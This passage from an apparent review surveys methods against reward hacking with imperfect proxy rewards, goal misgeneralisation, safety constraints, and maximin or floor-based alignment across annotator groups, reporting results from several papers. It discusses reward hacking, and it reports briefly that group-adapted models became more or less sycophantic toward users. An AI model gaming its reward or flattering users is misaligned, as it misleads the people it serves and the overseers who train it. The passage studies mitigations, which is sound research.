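Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty instead.

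A newer approach considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, measure the correlation r on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as a model before further training. They put all rewards on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The worst case then has a formula, and the AI chooses the policy that maximises

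$$r\,m(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)-m(\pi)^2}$$

Here m(π) is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ²(π) measures how far its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.6. A policy with m = 2 and χ² = 13 has a worst case of 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. A second policy, with m = 1 and χ² = 1.25, has a worst case of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The AI therefore chooses the second policy, although its average proxy reward is half as high. If the true reward is in the set and the chosen policy's worst case is positive, that policy is certain to beat the reference policy.

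Liu and colleagues compared this method with ORPO, which trains on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. They used five tasks in which the proxy has known flaws. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes, and in the pandemic task it leaves out political costs. The language-model task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

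| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose monitoring | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training's gain in true reward was about 25 per cent smaller than ORPO's in the traffic task, 27 per cent smaller in tomato watering and 35 per cent smaller in the language-model task. It did better than ORPO in the other two tasks. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because Liu and colleagues tuned ORPO using the true reward, which an engineer wouldn't have. When they averaged performance over 1,000 reward functions that fitted the proxy in the traffic and pandemic tasks, max-min training did best across a wide range of correlations.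 How much performance it sacrifices on average therefore depends on whether "average performance" means performance on the one true reward or across all the reward functions that might have been true.

All the worst cases in the table are negative, while the reference policy scores exactly 0, so by the method's own standard, keeping the reference policy would have been better in all five tasks. Either training didn't find the best policy for the objective or the estimates of χ² were poor. The improvement over ORPO is large, but the guarantee of beating the reference policy did not apply.

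A narrower candidate set produced positive worst cases. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's features, a version of the method designed for such rewards had a worst case of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But the true rewards included features that the designer had missed when writing the proxies. When the candidate set included those features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee had depended on leaving them out.

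Too much caution was as harmful as too little. In tomato watering, max-min training earned a true reward of 8.24 on the original scale when r was 0.4, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy, but it earned only 0.13 when r was 0.1 and 0.37 when r was 0.9. A low r makes training more cautious because it admits more reward functions, and so many of these are strange that protecting against them ruins performance on the real one.

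The language-model task also included an ensemble, which raised the proxy score more than max-min or ORPO did but improved the true reward least. The true reward rose from 15.97 to 16.12 with the ensemble, to 16.32 with max-min and to 16.51 with ORPO. This is a single test with small models, but it fits the worry that reward models share mistakes.

### When caution costs little

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

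Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, and may never correct a mouse that has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 per cent of the training mazes, this mouse loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. Training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible average could therefore produce such a mouse, which would fail in almost every maze if the cheese later moved.

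Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that searches for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary presents more of those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the mouse stays within that margin of the best possible result on any mix of mazes.

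In this idealised form, caution barely reduces performance, because the mouse can see which maze it is in and behave differently in each one. An AI that is unsure about its reward function can't see which function is right, so it has to make one choice that works for all of them. This is why caution reduces performance more in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Maximin would work worse than minimax regret in this setting. Some mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. An adversary that selects for low scores can keep choosing these mazes, from which the mouse learns nothing. Regret in these mazes is zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret does not choose them. Maximin had the same weakness when a pessimistic theory gave every health programme a score of 5.

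Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds, using some training mazes where the true and mistaken goals conflict. Ordinary training failed in two of the worlds until about 10 per cent of the training mazes contained this conflict, and in the third until about 1 per cent did. In the corner-cheese world, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The strongest method succeeded in every world even when only 1 training maze in 100,000 contained the conflict, but it had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each maze.

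One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests when it estimated regret from experience. High scores were hard to reach by chance, so the adversary underestimated the regret in the mazes that mattered. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, so it can teach an AI to pursue the goal its designers specified but can't correct a mistake in that goal.

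### Constraints as a worst case

A safety limit can be written as a worst case too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train an AI against a range of possible objectives, including some that depend on the whole pattern of its behaviour, such as how widely it explores. Their framework includes training with safety limits as a special case. If V₀ is the cost to minimise, V₁ a measure of harm and τ the limit on harm, the AI solves

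$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\;\big[V_0(\pi)+\lambda\,(V_1(\pi)-\tau)\big]$$

The adversary does best by setting the penalty λ to zero when harm is below the limit and to its maximum, Λ, when harm is above it. The AI therefore ignores harm below the limit and counts each unit above it as a penalty of Λ. If breaking the limit by one unit would lower the cost by 50, a maximum penalty of 100 per unit prevents this but a maximum of 20 doesn't. The limit becomes absolute only if the penalty has no maximum.

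Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-70m, to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. The training objective improved and then levelled off, as their theory predicts. They tested whether the method converges but did not measure how much it reduces helpfulness, so its effect on average performance remains unknown.

An absolute constraint forbids an act regardless of the benefits. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a short list of hard constraints, one of which forbids helping to create biological weapons with the potential for mass casualties. These constraints limit Claude's own actions rather than giving it goals to promote, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Claude also remains free to do anything the constraints don't prohibit. This avoids the paralysis of the shutdown design, in which two opposite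 value models can together rule out every useful action.

Constraints are also easier to apply than maximin because they need no common scale. They should interfere little with ordinary use, since few requests come near the prohibited acts. But a list of constraints covers only dangers that someone foresaw. The designer who forgot about lava would have forgotten to prohibit it, whereas a robot using inverse reward design could still avoid it. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that a designer can patch a reward function to rule out any particular failure once it is identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

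Refusing to act can also do harm. The firefighting robot could satisfy every rule against injuring people by staying outside the building. And if a constraint covered any act with even a tiny chance of causing a prohibited result, Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago would apply again. A workable constraint therefore needs a threshold for how likely the result must be, and that requires the probability judgements that maximin was meant to avoid.

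### Accepting a lower average for less variance

Developers can also instruct a model to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in exchange for lower variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. This leaves more to the model's judgement than a constraint does, and it allows a large enough benefit to justify some risk. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty is one way to make such an instruction precise. With credences as weights, the health programmes compare as follows:

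| Programme | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.5 | 258.8 |
| B | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| C | 38.0 | 6.3 |

An AI that subtracts λ times the variance from the average picks A if λ is below about 0.11 and B if it is above. It never picks C, maximin's choice, because C has a lower average and a higher variance than B. An AI instructed to reduce variance can therefore be very cautious without following maximin.

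Variance is a crude measure of danger, though, because it counts scores above the average as well as those below it. Programme E, which scores 80, 70 and 32, is at least as good as C on every theory. But its scores vary more, so the AI would prefer C to E if λ were above about 1.03. Maximin ranks the two equally. A developer who wants caution without this fault should penalise bad outcomes rather than variance, for example by using conditional value at risk, which never ranks an option lower for having a better score.

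## What happens when a language model is trained for its worst-served users?

Developers train language models on the choices of many people, who often want different answers. One response is to train the model to do better for the group it serves worst. This is maximin over people rather than over moral theories, so the arguments from fairness apply to it.

### What ordinary training does with disagreement

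In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick one. Developers pool the choices without regard to who made them and fit a single reward model r, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

The larger the gap between two answers' rewards, the more often annotators should pick the better one.

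With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, this procedure ranks answers as a Borda count does, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 51 per cent of users rank three answers P, Q, R from best to worst, and the other 49 per cent rank them Q, R, P. P scores 51 per cent. Everyone prefers Q to R and 49 per cent prefer Q to P, so Q scores the average, 74.5 per cent, and the reward model ranks it first. If the second group shrinks to 1 per cent of users, P scores 99 per cent and Q 50.5 per cent, so the reward model ranks P first, although the small group likes it least. Ordinary training can therefore protect a large minority of users while failing to protect a small one.

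A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by distortion, which is the best average utility a model could give its users divided by the average it gives them after training. They found that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more reliably. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that standard training is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that limits how large a learned reward can be, and focus on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model tends to give before this training.

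This dispute is about the average, and even a perfect average can leave a few people badly off.

### Training on the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made the best-known early attempt to train a language model by maximin over groups. Their method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developer expects to find.
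2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own annotators, and return to step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Work out the average reward that the language model earns from each reward model, and find the lowest.
5. Take a training step that raises that reward, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. Return to step 4, since another group may now be the worst served.

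Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. The idea is easy to see with two groups. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators pick the longer of two answers 90 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent pick it 10 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 74 per cent. This misses the majority's rate by 16 points and the minority's by 64. In general, if φ\* describes the pooled reward model and φ\*ᵤ the reward model of group u,

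$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here η(u) is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D bounds the size of the reward model's features. The error is largest for small, unusual groups, and a second theorem shows that it also affects the trained model's behaviour.

The theorem is a good argument for finding out what each group wants, but a weaker one for maximin. It compares the trained model with one built for a single group. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared model can match both groups' own models, whether developers train it for the average or for the worst-served group.

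The experiments used models that are now very old. In the first, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin version wrote reviews that were positive and short. The groups didn't really conflict, since a review can be both.

In the larger experiments, GPT-4 acted as the annotators, with 30 training users in each of two groups. The method sorted all 60 users into the correct groups after four rounds. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller one fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original 7-billion-parameter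 model, judging first by group 1's preferences and then by group 2's.

| Test | Maximin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, group 1 ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

For group 2, the smaller group, maximin scores 10 to 15 points higher than the lopsided single reward. But the maximin model's training users came equally from both groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, group 2 gains 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, 2 points is about one answer. Group 1 did no worse with maximin in these tests.

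The method also has to compare reward levels between groups. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't supply these levels because it uses only the differences between rewards, so a developer has to set a zero point for each group in some other way, as with moral theories.

An older experiment suggests that the choice of rule sometimes makes no difference. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a divided group could endorse. The system wrote 16 statements, predicted how much each person would agree with each, and picked the one with the highest average. The researchers also tried other welfare functions and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. One likely reason is that the model had already learned to write consensus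 statements, so few of the 16 would have pleased most people while angering someone.

### A floor for every annotator

Developers can also protect the worst served with a floor, as some of the rules between averaging and maximin do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this harm-bounded alignment. The model π maximises average welfare, provided that nobody falls below a set level:

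$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{n} w_n\,U_n(\pi) \qquad \text{subject to } U_n(\pi)\ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

Uₙ is how much better the model's choices are for person n than random choices between answers, wₙ is that person's weight, and bₙ is the floor. A floor of zero is always achievable, because a model that picks at random gives everyone zero. At the highest floor that everyone can reach, the rule becomes maximin with the average as a tie-breaker. It then satisfies strong Pareto, which plain maximin violates.

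Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained with a floor behaves as if it were maximising an ordinary weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They also prove that each further rise in the floor reduces average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

The health example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the model can mix three styles of answer, A, B and C, for groups making up 60, 39 and 1 per cent of users respectively.

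| Floor | Best mix | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 77.5 |
| 20 | Half A, half B | 63.7 |
| 30 | B | 49.8 |
| 31 | Half B, half C | 43.9 |
| 32 | C | 38.0 |

Each point added to the floor lowers average welfare by about 1.4 points until the floor reaches 30, and by 5.9 points after that. To get the half-and-half mix of A and B by maximising a weighted average, the developer would have to count the smallest group as 58 per cent of users instead of 1 per cent. To get any mix of B and C, the developer would have to count that group as 86 per cent.

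Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on real preferences from 2,387 annotators in five countries. They estimated how much weight each annotator gives to 15 features of an answer. Maximising average welfare without a floor left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, and so did standard training. With a floor, nobody fell below it. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. Removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

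That last finding can support either side. A critic will say it shows Arrow's objection in real data, since a few unusual people hold down the welfare of thousands. A defender can reply that the model would otherwise harm these people, and that protecting them unsurprisingly requires some sacrifice. The level of the guaranteed minimum matters more than the principle. "No worse than random" is a modest guarantee, but maximin would keep raising the minimum long after everyone had reached that level.

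### Who counts as worst served?

A developer who trains a model for its worst-served group has to decide what the groups are, and a satisfied group can contain very dissatisfied people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two rates matches the overall rate of 50 per cent but is wrong about both groups.

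Dividing people more finely exposes such errors. It also makes maximin more cautious. A group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting the group can lower the minimum but never raise it. Smaller groups make the estimates noisier. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each annotator as a separate group, with an average of 57 comparisons each. The preferences they fitted predicted about three quarters of the choices they had held out for testing.

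Noise is a particular problem when estimating a minimum. Suppose 2,387 people are all equally satisfied, at 50, and each estimate has a standard error of 5. The lowest estimate will typically be about 33, so the developer will prioritise someone who is no less satisfied than anyone else.

Noisy labels can also give a whole group too much influence. In a simple example, two groups want opposite answers, and each chooses its preferred answer 95 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the second group's choices are recorded the wrong way round, the data show that group choosing its preferred answer only 77 per cent of the time. With each group's disliked answer set at zero, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a reward of 2.9 for the first group and only 1.2 for the second. Maximin then equalises the groups' average rewards by giving the second group's preferred answer 71 per cent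 of the time, even if that group is only 1 per cent of users.

One remedy is to collect better data about the people whom the model understands least. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for a fifth of the comparisons and must let an AI guess the rest. They give each person a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Their algorithm then buys the label with the highest value of

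$$s\;\times\; w\;\times\;(U+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

where s is the expected reduction in error, w is the person's weight, and ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1 the algorithm maximises average accuracy. As ρ falls, it approaches maximin. In the main tests ρ was −5 and ε was 0.5, so an equally informative label from someone at 0.6 counted about four times as much as one from someone at 0.9.

Ding and colleagues also doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people. Training on AI guesses alone gave lower average predictive accuracy than training on correct labels throughout, and models trained on the resulting labels recovered 75 to 86 per cent of that gap. The people in this test were synthetic personas, so the figure may not apply to real annotators. A rule close to maximin is still promising here, because everyone's label error is on the same scale and nobody has to compare one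 person's satisfaction with another's.

Better data won't help if people misreport on purpose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under standard training, people always benefit from acting as though their preferences were stronger than they are, at least when annotators' choices are partly random. Maximin can reverse this incentive. In the example with noisy labels, the second group would gain the same advantage by deliberately answering a fifth of the questions against its own preferences, because it would then appear harder to satisfy and training would favour it more.

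Some rules remove the incentive to lie. One is to have the model settle each question as a randomly chosen annotator would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain from misreporting under this rule. But average welfare among the 2,387 annotators was 26 per cent below the best achievable, and some of them were still worse off than they would have been under random choice.

### Giving different people different answers

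Much of the conflict disappears if the model can treat users differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method for groups that the developer names in advance, which may overlap. The method keeps a lottery over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries of all their groups. Each time a user compares answers, it updates the lottery and weight of every group that user belongs to. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that the best shared lottery can offer the whole population.

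Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The algorithm saw one simulated choice per person. They compared each group's average rating with what the best fixed mix of coffees would have given that group. The worst-served group got about 93 per cent of that benchmark (a distortion of 1.08). With a method that learned one mix for everybody, the figure was about 78 per cent (1.28). Serving coffees at random did better than the shared mix, at about 89 per cent (1.12), because the shared mix raised the population's average by making several groups worse off.

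In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people with different backgrounds. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 when each group had its own lottery and 1.36 when all groups shared one. Random answers did much worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were false.

The method compares each group's result with what that group could have had, so it is closer to minimax regret than to maximin, and a group that dislikes all coffee doesn't dominate the outcome. The guarantee covers only a group's average, though. To estimate the preferences of a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as precisely as those of the whole population, the developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The method also can't help with decisions that everyone shares, such as the city's choice of health programme.

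Giving each group its own model doesn't guarantee equal benefits either. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to 13 American demographic groups, using equal amounts of data for the groups they compared. With their most effective training method, every group's model became better at predicting the most common answer in that group. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for all five characteristics they studied, and the widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans, and their lead roughly doubled. Training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to them, and these changes differed by group, so a model can match a group's opinions more closely and still serve its members worse.

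### Do people want the worst off to come first?

Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would choose to put the worst off first. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five discussed how to distribute income without knowing which income they would receive, and their choice affected how much they were paid. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed minimum income or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Most groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

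Laura Weidinger and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Their five studies had 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer players. Some players had dense woodland and others had sparse. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-placed players. Those who didn't yet know their own position chose to help the worst placed more often than those who did. They were also more likely to explain their choice by fairness and to keep it once they learned their position. Attitudes to risk did not explain the difference well.

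The two results are compatible. Weidinger and colleagues offered people two principles, neither of which was an average with a floor. Someone who wants a decent minimum and then the largest total might well choose to help the worst off if the only alternative is to ignore them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer included the average with a floor, and most people chose it. Together the experiments favour something like harm-bounded alignment over maximin, although choosing a principle for a small group in a laboratory differs considerably from choosing one for a model with a billion users.

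Language models don't put the worst off first by default. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. They measured efficiency by the number of successes relative to cost. Their fairness score was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks.

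| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models | 0.42 to 0.64 | 35 to 69 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 39 |
| Recipients with the best record so far | 0.25 | 122 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, but the models' scores suggest that they were inefficient as well as unfair. Every model was less fair than random choice, and even the most efficient one achieved little more than half the efficiency of a simple rule that followed past results. A real utilitarian would have been much more efficient. Part of the problem was that several highly rated models relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on how the recipients actually performed.

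Newer models have since replaced these, and counting tasks is a poor measure of how well off anyone is. The more lasting worry is that if a developer leaves the distributive rule to the model's own judgement, whoever writes the prompt can easily change it. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening models with penalties for inequality and promising them rewards for equality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency.
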